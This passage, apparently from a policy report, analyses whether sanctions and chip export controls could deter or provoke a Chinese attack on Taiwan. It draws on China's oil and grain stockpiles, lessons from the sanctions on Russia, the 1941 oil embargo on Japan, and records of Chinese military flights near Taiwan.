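China's economy is worth close to $20 trillion a year, so the range is roughly $200 billion to $500 billion. Even the higher figure is less than China normally adds in a year of growth. But a model that assumes China will find new trading partners probably understates the losses in the first few months, before it has found them. A war would also do damage that sanctions alone would not. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that China would lose nearly 17 per cent of its GDP in the first year of a war over Taiwan, counting lost chips, disrupted shipping, financial panic and the collapse of trade with America's allies.

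### What it would cost the senders

In April 2024, the same two organisations looked at China's possible responses in Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience*. If the whole G7 imposed sanctions, about $358 billion of its annual goods exports to China and $460 billion of its direct investment there would be at risk. The G7 also depends on more than $477 billion of Chinese goods that Beijing could withhold. In China, nearly 45 million jobs depend on G7 demand, and most of them would be at risk at least temporarily.

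Some narrow sanctions would cost the G7 much more if China retaliated. Sanctions on China's aerospace industry would directly affect about $2.2 billion of G7 exports, but Beijing could respond by refusing another $33 billion of aircraft and parts. The Atlantic Council and Rhodium concluded that the largest financial sanctions are less credible as a threat because they would damage both sides, and that they would be politically difficult to impose over anything short of an invasion or war. A quarantine would therefore probably bring much weaker sanctions, although some G7 governments have told China that it could face economic penalties for acts short of invasion.

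*Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) considers how America's partners would respond to strong signs that China would attack Taiwan within three to six months. It finds that Australia, Japan and Britain would be very unlikely to impose sanctions before an attack without heavy American pressure. Japan would have to think about the more than 100,000 Japanese citizens living in China.

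For *Whither the Coalition?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interviewed officials and experts from Singapore, India and Germany. The paper reports deep doubts in all three countries about the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan. Their willingness to join sanctions against China would vanish quickly if Taiwan seemed to have started the crisis. Many foreign companies would obey American sanctions whatever their governments did, because they need dollars.

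If Beijing thought sanctions from a broad coalition and from America alone equally likely, it would expect to lose about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year, halfway between RAND's two figures. CSIS's *Sunk Costs* argues that Chinese leaders probably already factor sanctions into any decision to attack, so repeating the threat wouldn't change much. Shatz thinks sanctions could still sway leaders choosing among several options, but would do little or nothing to stop an invasion they had already decided on.

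### What China learned from Russia

The sanctions on Russia in 2022 showed Chinese officials what to prepare for. Of more than 21,000 sanctions, the freezing of the Russian central bank's reserves alarmed Chinese analysts most, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War*. Governments had treated such reserves as untouchable even at the height of the Cold War. Michael Hirson, a former US Treasury attaché in Beijing, writes in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of Countersanctions Strategies* that the speed and unity of the Western response stunned many people in China.

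Within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China set up a group of officials from several agencies to study the sanctions on Russia. The Wall Street Journal revealed the group's work in *China Is Studying Russia’s Sanctions Evasion to Prepare for Taiwan Conflict* (Kantchev and Wei, 2024). The group reports regularly to China's leaders on how to soften similar sanctions, especially in a conflict over Taiwan. *China explores ways to circumvent sanctions using Russia's example* (Artemchuk, 2024), a summary of the Journal's report, adds that officials travel to Moscow to meet the Russian central bank and finance ministry. Russia had built up its own financial system and moved some reserves out of dollars before the war, which gave it time to adapt. People close to Beijing's decision-making told the Journal that the group was preparing for an extreme case and that its existence did not mean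 an invasion was coming.

*China weighs options to blunt U.S. sanctions in a Taiwan conflict* (Baptista, 2023) describes a Reuters review of more than 200 Chinese policy papers and academic articles written after February 2022. Discussion of American sanctions rose by half in the first year of the war in Ukraine. Several researchers at China's central bank wanted to answer any freeze of Chinese assets by seizing American companies' assets and freezing American investment and pension funds in China. Others proposed pricing trade in gold, pricing lithium and oil in yuan, building emergency supplies of iron, copper and nickel, and creating a network of sanctioned companies that would sell one another discounted goods.

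Some authors thought closer ties to the West would make China safer. Chen Hongxiang, who works at a branch of the central bank, examined what would happen if China lost access to SWIFT and concluded that more cooperation with the United States was the best protection. Yu Yongding, a former adviser to the bank, doubted that Washington would seize trillions of dollars when the two economies were so closely linked. The central bank said its employees' papers expressed personal views, and Reuters could not establish how much influence any of them had.

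The idea that trade makes China safer has lasted. In February 2026 the Taipei Times carried a Reuters report on policy papers that urge Beijing to tie other countries so closely to China that breaking away under American pressure would hurt them too much. Ni Feng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in 2024 that "anti-decoupling" should be China's main response to American competition. These ties make sanctions less likely, but they also give China more to lose if other countries impose them anyway.

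The study group and the first of these papers came before Washington introduced the AI chip controls in October 2022, so the controls did not start the effort, though they may have made it more urgent.

### Money, food and laws

China has had only modest success in protecting its reserves. At the end of 2025 it still held about $3.4 trillion in foreign currency. Its reported gold was worth about $320 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2022. That was mainly because the price had risen, as the central bank had increased the amount it held by only about 15 per cent.

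China's reserves are so hard to move because of its exports. A country that sells more than it buys must accumulate claims on foreigners or buy something it can store. *While the world scrambles for oil, China sits on full tanks* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, reports that Beijing has put some of its surplus into oil and other commodities since the West froze Russia's assets. But the oil China added to its stocks in 2025, around 400 million barrels, would have cost roughly $27 billion, or just over 2 per cent of that year's goods surplus of about $1.2 trillion.

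China opened its own system for clearing yuan payments, CIPS, in 2015, and the value it handled rose by about 80 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Chinese officials put the yuan's share of the country's goods trade at close to 30 per cent in 2025. A newer platform, mBridge, lets banks in several countries exchange digital versions of their currencies without using dollars. By late 2025 it had processed about $55 billion in total, or about three days of China's goods trade.

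Russia's trade with China shows that yuan payments can keep trade going under sanctions. The two countries now settle most of their trade, worth $245 billion in 2024, in roubles and yuan. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, judges that these payment channels have reduced Western leverage without ending it. But Russia had little choice about accepting yuan. Other countries have less reason to hold a currency that Beijing's controls make hard to move or invest abroad, and lifting those controls could let money flood out of China.

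China is well prepared for a shortage of grain. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China holds close to half of the world's wheat stocks and more than half of its rice and maize stocks. China is more vulnerable to losing soybeans, because it imports more than 100 million tonnes a year and grows about 20 million. Most of the soybeans are used to feed pigs and poultry, so losing the imports would make meat scarce and expensive but would not cause famine. Brazil, the largest supplier, might refuse to join sanctions, but ships carrying its soybeans would still have to get through a war zone.

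Beijing has also passed laws that let it retaliate against sanctions. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government freeze the assets of people and companies involved in sanctions on China, and lets Chinese companies sue firms that comply with them. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths that would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips. It suspended the widest of these controls a month later in a truce with Washington. Rhodium expects Beijing to restrict exports of goods that are hard to replace, such as rare earths, drug ingredients and graphite, rather than match every sanction, which would eliminate too many Chinese jobs.

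### The Iran war as a test of the oil buffer

China is the world's largest oil importer, and American and Chinese planners have long seen cutting off its oil by sea as one of America's strongest threats. China bought heavily before the 2026 Iran war, adding an average of 1.1 million barrels a day to its stocks in 2025, according to an estimate by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Axios' *China stockpiled huge amounts of oil before Iran war* (2026) reports that China had stored far more than any other country.

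The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the war soon closed most of the Strait of Hormuz. Some people around Donald Trump thought this would strengthen America's position on Taiwan. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Iran war could give US leverage over China and Taiwan*, one of them guessed that China would need years to replace 5.4 million barrels of oil a day. In May the energy researcher Gabriel Collins, who co-wrote *Silicon Hegemon*, estimated that China's stockpile of 1.4 billion barrels would nominally cover 120 days of imports. But refineries need minimum stocks to keep operating, so Collins (2026) thought they would have to cut output after 60 to 90 days, and put the limit at around mid-July.

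China avoided such a limit, mainly because it bought and used less oil. Its seaborne crude imports fell from 11.5 million barrels a day in February to 6 million in June, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026). Refineries cut production, and Beijing stopped most exports of petrol, diesel and jet fuel to its neighbours.

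China doesn't publish its oil stocks, so *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again* (Russell, 2026) estimates changes in them by subtracting the oil that refineries processed from the sum of imports and domestic production.

| Month in 2026 | Estimated change in stocks (barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| May | −500,000 |
| June | −940,000 |
| July | +210,000 |
| August | −640,000 |

Over these four months China used about 57 million barrels from storage, less than 5 per cent of its stocks. It had added so much early in the year that its stocks at the end of August were still about 80 million barrels higher than on 1 January. It drew them down faster in early September, leaving 1.23 billion barrels in onshore tanks. By October imports had recovered to 9.88 million barrels a day, the most since March but still well below a year earlier, according to customs figures carried by the Thai news site RYT9.

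*China Stockpiled Oil, and Now It Could Dominate the Energy Landscape* (Elliott and Bradsher, 2026) reports that former American officials think fear of losing oil may no longer deter Beijing from blockading or invading Taiwan. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, said it would be a "profound and important shift" if Chinese leaders came to feel less vulnerable than they and others had assumed. In the decision rule, a successful test lowers Chinese leaders' estimate of C, even if their stocks haven't changed.

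The test was much easier than a war over Taiwan would be. China could still import nearly 9 million barrels a day in August, whereas in a war the US Navy might try to stop every tanker. The next table assumes it succeeds. China would then produce 4.3 million barrels a day and receive about 1 million by pipeline from Russia and Kazakhstan. The table counts only half to three-quarters of the stored crude as usable, the share Collins's estimate implies.

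| What China does | Daily shortfall (millions of barrels) | How long the crude lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Refines as much as in August 2026 | 8.6 | 70 to 110 days |
| Stops exporting fuel | 7.6 | 80 to 120 days |
| Stops exporting fuel and cuts its own use by a quarter | 4.4 | 140 to 210 days |

These rough figures leave out stocks of refined fuel, which would add some time. They suggest that an oil cut-off would hardly affect a war that ended within two months but could matter a great deal in one that lasted a year. Oil is also only part of China's energy supply. According to Sun (2026), *How Does the Iran War Affect China’s Energy Security?*, China is 85 per cent self-sufficient in energy overall, largely because of coal. Taiwan has small gas stocks, so if each side blockaded the other, it would run short of electricity long before China ran out of diesel.

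### What remains exposed

Exports are the largest gap in China's preparations, because no stockpile can replace foreign customers. Shatz and colleagues call how well China has prepared perhaps the biggest unknown in judging sanctions, but they note that its economy and employment still depend heavily on exports. China could pay exporters to keep their workers for a time, but permanently replacing demand from the G7 would be much harder because Chinese households have been slow to spend more.

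China also still needs foreign technology that it can't quickly copy. Its new C919 airliner uses engines from a joint venture between GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Chinese fabs supply only a minority of the chips the country needs, and they depend on foreign machines, parts and materials. Naoko Aoki of RAND lists Japan's silicon wafers and its machines for coating and developing wafers in EUV lithography among Tokyo's best means of pressure. China has no EUV machines, so losing the EUV equipment would matter less. Losing the wafers would matter immediately, as would losing photoresist, which goes bad within months.

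### Can a threat survive being carried out?

A threat deters a country from attacking only if attacking would leave it worse off than not attacking. If China already can't buy Nvidia's best chips, a wartime ban on them would not make it worse off. This is why McKinney and Harris warn that nothing would be left to take away, and the same reasoning applies to chipmaking machines.

The G7 still has a great deal to withhold from China. In 2023 the Atlantic Council and Rhodium listed chip controls among the measures already in use against China, but said all of them were on a far smaller scale than they would be in a Taiwan crisis. Shatz says the chip controls have set back China's development of advanced semiconductors, but calls them "very low levels of sanctions" by wartime standards. If China would otherwise buy $50 billion to $100 billion of AI chips a year, the purchases it has lost equal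 2 or 3 per cent of the $3 trillion in flows that the largest financial sanctions would disrupt. AI chips may be worth more to Beijing than their price, but they would have to be worth many times more for the controls to use up most of the sanctions the G7 can threaten.

Threatening to cut off AI chips is also poorly suited to wartime, because chips already delivered keep working for years after sales stop, and China would probably stockpile them before attacking. Fabs constantly use up photoresist and spare parts, so stopping those supplies would reduce China's existing production. Much of that threat remains available because ASML still services its older machines in China and Japan still sells photoresist there. A country that wanted to save its strongest threats for a war would do better to keep supplying photoresist, parts and servicing than to sell China more AI chips.

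Washington can't both refuse to sell China a chip now and threaten to stop selling it later. Refusal makes China's forces weaker than they would have been, which affects p, the chance that an attack succeeds, while the threat affects C. The case for refusing to sell AI chips is fairly strong, since a later cutoff would be slow to hurt China. The case for refusing to sell ordinary phone and car chips is weak, because China's factories would run short within weeks of a cutoff and its army needs few of these chips.

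The controls may also make other threats more believable. They show that Washington will accept some losses to American companies, and that the Dutch and Japanese governments will sometimes follow. But Washington's decision to license the H200 in return for a 25 per cent tariff could persuade Beijing that money weakens American resolve.

Over time, the controls do more to weaken the threat of wartime sanctions by pushing Chinese fabs towards domestic machines and materials, because the G7 can no longer withhold any part that Chinese companies learn to make. But the sanctions on Russia would probably have pushed Beijing the same way even if Washington had never restricted AI chips.

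### Preparation for war or ordinary caution

China could be stockpiling oil because it is planning a war or because it fears one in the Middle East. A Taipei Times column on China's oil buying in September 2025 gave several motives, the simplest being that Chinese officials are good traders who buy when oil is cheap. It warned readers to be sceptical of anyone who claimed to know the Communist Party's plans. Axios also mentions low prices, along with the risk of sanctions on China's suppliers and a new energy law. The Iran war later showed that ordinary caution was reason enough to stockpile.

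A stockpile is weak evidence that a government is planning a war. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government planning a war would build one 95 per cent of the time and a merely cautious government 80 per cent of the time. Someone who put the chance that Beijing was planning a war at 10 per cent should then raise it to just under 12 per cent on learning about the stockpile.

Energy data can still give useful warning of war. In testimony to the USCC, Collins (2024) noted that Germany's energy industry was on a war footing years before its army marched into the Rhineland in 1936, and argued that Chinese producers and shippers could give similar clues. The best clues would be acts that make sense only if war is near, such as continuing to buy oil at very high prices, rationing fuel at home while storage tanks are full, or suddenly moving China's reserves out of Western banks at a loss.

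In the late summer of 2026, China let its crude stocks fall and raised its exports of refined fuel to nearly 1 million barrels a day, when profits on diesel and petrol were high. A government that expected a blockade within months would have kept that fuel. This is good evidence that Beijing was not about to attack that autumn, though we can infer little from it about China's plans for 2028.

Even if China is protecting itself from sanctions only out of caution, that protection lowers C and can make an attack more likely later. *What China is Learning from the West's Sanctions against Russia* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that China's measures may weaken the deterrent effect of broad sanctions but that its trade with Europe still gives Europe some leverage. China could now get through the first months of a war without much foreign oil or grain, but a long loss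 of its export markets would hurt it nearly as much as it would have in 2022. Its preparations therefore lower C much more for leaders who expect a quick victory and brief sanctions than for leaders who expect the war and sanctions to last for years.

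## Compare the case with Japan in 1941 and other embargoes

People who fear that chip controls could lead to war often point to the American oil embargo on Japan, which began about four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. "Chips is like oil back then," the investor Ray Dalio said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* asked in 2020 whether the ban on selling chips to Huawei could lead to war within five months. No war followed, but the embargo on Japan shows that cutting off a vital import can push a government into war.

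### How the oil stopped

Japan invaded China in 1937 and was still fighting there four years later, relying largely on American fuel. *From the 1941 US Freeze on Japanese Assets to a De Facto Embargo* (Ahn 2024, in Korean) cites an estimate that the United States supplied 73 per cent of the oil Japan needed in 1938. Another estimate puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at 71 per cent.

Washington restricted other goods first. In July 1940 Franklin Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some kinds of steel and scrap iron, according to Defense Media Network, and that autumn he extended the ban to all scrap. The fuel ban covered only petrol of 87 octane or more, so Japan bought lower grades. By January 1941 it was buying ordinary American petrol at five times the average 1939 rate.

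Roosevelt kept selling Japan crude oil because he expected an embargo to cause a war. On 18 July 1941, with Japan about to occupy southern Indochina, he told his cabinet that stopping all oil would drive the Japanese into the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and "would mean war in the Pacific". Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau recorded this in his diary, published online by the St. Louis Fed (1941). Six days later, Roosevelt (1941) said publicly in *Remarks to the Volunteer Participation Committee of the Office of Civilian Defense* that selling Japan oil had kept war out of the South Pacific for two years.

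The next day his government announced that it was freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch did the same. A Japanese importer needed one licence to export American oil and another to release the money to pay for it. Officially, Japan could still buy some oil. On 31 July Roosevelt approved a proposal by Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, to limit sales to 1935–36 levels (Welles, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*). But a committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, never released the money. By mid-August Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million worth of oil and had export licences for $180,000 of it, but the committee blocked payment even for that.

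### Did Roosevelt intend a total embargo?

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off Japan's oil. Ahn describes two older accounts in which he wanted some oil to keep flowing, with Irvine Anderson blaming a bureaucratic tangle for stopping it and Jonathan Utley blaming Acheson. Ahn doubts that a president who expected an embargo to cause war would have let his officials impose one against his wishes. Notes from a cabinet meeting on 24 July show that Roosevelt refused to exempt oil from the freeze and wanted a policy he could change from day to day. When Japan's ambassador complained on 28 August that the oil had stopped, Roosevelt just repeated the official quota. Lehmann (2009) goes further and calls the embargo purposeful, the result of a strategy that dated from soon after the First World War.

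The documents fit Ahn's account best. Roosevelt approved a limit on sales, then tolerated a total ban that he could have ended with a single order. His officials had reasons to think the danger had fallen. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking America, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. In August Japan proposed a summit, which Ahn thinks American leaders took as a sign that the pressure was working.

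Chip controls could become stricter in the same way, because officials can turn a partial restriction into a near-total one by refusing licences, without any new rule. The foreign government then has to guess from the refusals what the president intends.

### Why Japan didn't wait

By September 1941 Japan's oil reserves were down to 50 million barrels, and its navy was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, according to an officer quoted in *The “Blood and Nukes for Oil” Wars*. At that rate the navy alone would have used up the reserves in just under two years. American officials had made a similar estimate that spring and concluded that if its oil imports stopped, Japan's only choice would be to seize the Dutch East Indies.

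Japan's leaders talked about the oil in the same terms. At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that stocks would last two years, or a year and a half in a war. On 6 September the government decided to be ready for war by late October if diplomacy failed. At a conference with the emperor on 5 November, the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said the armed forces would have no oil in two years, and that he feared Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it did nothing.

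The naval balance was also about to worsen for Japan. Its planners thought their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as America's in late 1941 but would be only 30 per cent by 1944. In late November the United States demanded that Japan withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. In the decision rule, the value of waiting (S) had fallen sharply, and the chance of success (p) would soon fall too. Japan attacked even though many of its leaders thought they would probably lose a long war.

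### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. This would explain why trade with America restrained Japan for years and then stopped doing so. Copeland gives an example that he and his critics discuss in a 2016 exchange (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). A country that doesn't trade has an economy of 100 units. Trade raises this to 110, but the country comes to rely on its partner, and its economy would fall to 85 if the partner cut it off.

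We can use these numbers to work out S. If leaders think trade will continue with probability q, the expected value of peace is 85 + 25q. If they value an attack at 95, they will wait when q is above 0.4 and attack when it is below. A country that had never traded would have 100 units and no reason to attack.

Self-sufficiency therefore has two opposite effects on the risk of war. If China makes more of its own chips, it has less to lose by fighting, which weakens the silicon shield. But it also has less to fear from a cut-off. If a cut-off would leave the economy at 97 instead of 85, China would do better to wait than to attack, however pessimistic its leaders were.

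The political scientist Patrick Shea objected that if expectations matter so much, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. He also argued that a country that loses its trade can adapt and return to its earlier level, say 100. Copeland replied that this is little comfort if its rivals have meanwhile reached 120 or 130. He added that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 and turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

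Shea also argued that war would have come with or without the embargo, and Copeland agreed. Copeland thinks Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions to draw Japan south instead. If Copeland is right, the embargo affected Japan's choice of enemy more than its decision to go to war. That would make 1941 a weaker precedent for the claim that an embargo can start a war that would not otherwise happen.

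Two months before the chip controls began, Copeland (2022) applied the theory to Taiwan in *When Trade Leads to War*. He warned that if Chinese officials suspected Washington of planning to cut off their access to Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island at once. He advised America to let China keep buying the chips even if it withheld the machines that make them. Washington then restricted both, and more than four years later China has not attacked. This is only slight evidence against the theory, because China can still buy most kinds of Taiwanese chips. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, Copeland's later warning is about "all-out" economic containment, which would go far beyond the present controls.

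### How well the analogy fits

| Feature | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it lost | American, British and Dutch oil, and most other foreign trade | The best AI chips and many chipmaking machines |
| Home supply | About 15 per cent of its oil, including from its colonies and Manchuria | About 60 per cent of its new AI computing power, and many mature chips |
| Deadline | Oil for 18 to 24 months | None, because installed chips keep working |
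| What conquest offered | Oil fields it could repair and pump | Fabs that probably wouldn't run without foreign supplies |
| Existing war | Fighting in China since 1937 | None |
| Way to end the restrictions | Withdraw from China and Indochina | No stated conditions |

The figure for China's computing power comes from the rough 2026 estimates used earlier.

Japan had a realistic plan to solve its oil problem by force. Dutch crews wrecked many of the wells before they left, but by 1943 the captured fields were producing about three-quarters as much oil as in 1940. American submarines then sank many of the tankers carrying the oil to Japan. Pham and Scholten point out that China couldn't solve its chip problem by taking territory.

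Japan also needed oil more urgently than China needs Nvidia's best chips. Its ships and aircraft would have stopped without oil, and it was already fighting a war that used up its supply. It could not meet America's terms without giving up what it had fought for since 1937. China trains AI models more slowly without the chips, but it can still build cars, phones and missiles.

The 1941 freeze resembles the wartime sanctions the G7 could impose more than it resembles the chip controls. It also resembles the "destructive sanctions" that Chen Wenling named in 2022 as the condition for seizing Taiwan and TSMC.

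Some features still match, at least partly. One is the feeling that time is running out, which *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, ChinaTalk's interview with the historian Nicholas Mulder, calls "temporal claustrophobia". Chinese leaders could feel it if they thought AI was about to give America a lasting military advantage, or if they wanted to halt Taiwan's chip output before the Arizona plants made that less useful. But China's navy is growing faster than America's, whereas Japan expected to fall further behind every year. This is somewhat reassuring, though *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that even a rising country may prefer war if a stronger one tries to hold back its growth.

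The other is a belief that the denial is permanent. Washington has not said what China could do to have the chip controls lifted, and past controls suggest they could widen. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western export controls in the Cold War, finds that American officials pushed to expand them whenever they felt more threatened, as they did after the Korean War broke out and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But the decision to license the H200 showed that controls can also loosen. Beijing still seems to be planning for permanent denial, and it has responded by building up its own chip industry. Japan tried something similar by making synthetic fuel from coal, but produced far too little.

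### Embargoes that did not lead to war

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The controls covered goods including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. They were much more like today's controls than the oil embargo was, because they too covered technology with both civilian and military uses and were meant to preserve a military lead. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviet Union smuggled, spied and bought through other countries, but it did not go to war over the controls.

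China faced harsher trade restrictions. ChinCom, a sister body of CoCom, restricted technology sales to China, and the United States banned nearly all trade with it from December 1950 until 1971. Chinese and American troops were already fighting in Korea when the ban began, so the ban did not cause that fighting. China shelled Kinmen twice in the 1950s, while the ban was in force, but it did so over its claim to Taiwan.

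These cases are only partly reassuring. The Soviet Union and Mao's China already traded little with the West, so in Copeland's terms they had little to lose from a cut-off. Neither had a claim to a nearby island that made the goods it was denied. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, which made war with America far more dangerous than it had been for Japan. That danger helps explain why those embargoes did not lead to war, but it also exists between America and China today.

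Shorter cut-offs have also ended peacefully. *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security* (Demir, 2023) describes how Chinese exports of refined rare earths to Japan were apparently disrupted for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. In 2019 Japan began requiring export licences for chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, American officials discussed seizing oil fields in the Gulf, but the embargo ended the following March. Countries can more easily tolerate a shortage they expect to be brief, as Copeland's theory predicts.

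### The error of starting from the wars

Studying only embargoes that were followed by war leaves out the ones that ended peacefully. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 pairs of rival countries had an embargo between them and 2 of those pairs went to war, while another 80 pairs had no embargo and 4 of them went to war. The war rate would be 10 per cent with an embargo and 5 per cent without, but an account of only the 2 wars that involved embargoes would make war seem a likely result of an embargo.

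Even that comparison would probably exaggerate the effect, because governments tend to impose embargoes on countries they already expect to fight. Japan's move into southern Indochina led to the freeze and also brought war closer by threatening the British and Dutch colonies.

Copeland's evidence has a related problem. He examined 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, found that trade mattered in 30 of them, and thinks his theory helps to explain 26 of those. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objected that the sample leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Copeland did study the years before each crisis, but each of those periods ended in a crisis. The sample could therefore miss cases in which trade prevented a conflict. Defenders of chip controls would make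 the opposite error if they cited CoCom, which did not lead to war, and left out Japan.

Fordham also thinks Copeland pays too little attention to Japanese politics. Assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with uncompromising leaders, and different leaders might have accepted decline rather than fight America. If so, the same embargo on another country could have ended differently.

The oil embargo is good evidence that a near-total cut-off can push a cornered government into a war it expects to lose. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of controls on one class of product that China can partly make for itself. Someone who put the chance of a Chinese attack in the next five years at 5 per cent might reasonably raise it to about 5.3 per cent because of the comparison with 1941, though the size of that increase is a judgement rather than a calculation. If Washington froze China's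 foreign assets or blocked its oil imports, the comparison would justify a much larger increase.

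## Check the record: chip rules and Chinese pressure on Taiwan since 2020

American chip rules have changed direction several times since 2020, so we can roughly check whether chip denial drives Chinese pressure on Taiwan. If it does, the pressure should rise after the rules tighten and fall after they loosen. The best evidence would be a large Chinese military exercise soon after a new chip rule, with no quarrel over Taiwan's status to explain it, or a Chinese military statement that gave chips as a reason.

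### Nine changes and China's answers

| Date | Change in US rules | Direction | Beijing's main response in trade and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2020 | Huawei loses access to TSMC | Tighter | Rules for a blacklist of foreign companies |
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to chips Nvidia had slowed to fit the 2022 limits | Tighter | Export licences for graphite, three days later |
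| December 2024–January 2025 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more machines; worldwide licensing plan, dropped in May 2025 | Tighter | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, one day later |
| April–May 2025 | Curbs on Nvidia's H20 chip, then on chip design software | Tighter | Slow licensing of rare earths, already under way because of US tariffs |
| July 2025 | Both curbs lifted | Looser | Warnings to Chinese companies against buying the H20 |
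| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries; suspended in November | Tighter | Wide export controls on rare earths, ten days later |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Looser | Limits on H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for computing rented abroad | Tighter | Too early to judge |

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to meet the American limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported the latest tightening on 17 November, two days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

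Beijing has usually answered chip rules with economic measures, often within days. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory company. A week after the December 2024 rule, its market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, and in September 2025 announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. China has also spent heavily on alternatives, and in May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with about $47 billion.

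These measures can win concessions. Washington lifted the limits on design software after China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. If China can win relief by withholding minerals, it has less reason to threaten Taiwan for it. Pham and Scholten say that China's commerce ministry has mostly used its mineral controls to react to others, though they consider the 2025 rules an escalation.

China was just as restrained when Taiwan restricted chips. A month after Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese entities, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The ban may have had little to do with chips, since the eight were mainly aerospace, drone and shipbuilding organisations and Beijing announced it on the first day of Taiwan's annual military drills. When news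 came in June 2026 that Taiwan might restrict all AI chip sales to China, a trade expert quoted by Global Times predicted "catastrophic consequences" for the island's chip industry, but the article contains no military threat.

### When Beijing refused the chips

Beijing has twice discouraged companies from buying a chip after Washington allowed its sale to China. In July 2025, soon after the H20 became available again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In 2026, Beijing limited imports of the H200.

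Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers, or holding out for better chips. Either way, it did not treat the shortage as an emergency.

The refusals also complicate this test, because a looser American rule did not always mean China got many more chips. If Chinese pressure on Taiwan fell after January 2026, the arrival of H200s can explain little of the drop. Beijing could still have eased the pressure because it expected better access later.

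### Flights near Taiwan

Taiwan's defence ministry counts Chinese military aircraft that enter the island's air defence identification zone, airspace outside its territory where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. The ministry began publishing daily reports only in September 2020, so the count for that year is less reliable.

| Year | Flights into the zone | Change from the previous year |
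|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 380 | – |
| 2021 | About 960 | +150% |
| 2022 | About 1,700 | +80% |
| 2023 | About 1,700 | Almost none |
| 2024 | 3,075 | +80% |
| 2025 | 3,764 | +22% |
| 2026, to November | About 1,800 | Down by nearly half |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 figure is an estimate. The monthly totals in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) add up to 2,558 flights around the island. About 72 per cent of flights entered the zone in the six months for which Taiwan Security Monitor's updates also give that number.

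The number of flights barely changed in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls. The big rise in 2024 came after the October 2023 tightening, but not immediately. Lin and colleagues found that flights fell to 64 in January 2024. The lasting increase began in May, when Lai Ching-te became president. From then until the end of 2025 China averaged 319 flights a month, more than double the average for the previous 28 months.

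Another lasting change began in August 2022, two months before Washington introduced the chip controls. After Nancy Pelosi's visit that month, Chinese aircraft began routinely crossing the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Strait. They had previously crossed it only a handful of times since the 1990s, according to The Daily Signal's *Countdown to 2027*.

### The large exercises

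| Exercise | Political event just before it | Last major change in chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 (no official name) | Pelosi's visit to Taipei | Tighter, about two years earlier |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | Then-president Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with the US House Speaker in California | Tighter, six months earlier |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Lai's inaugural speech | Tighter, seven months earlier |
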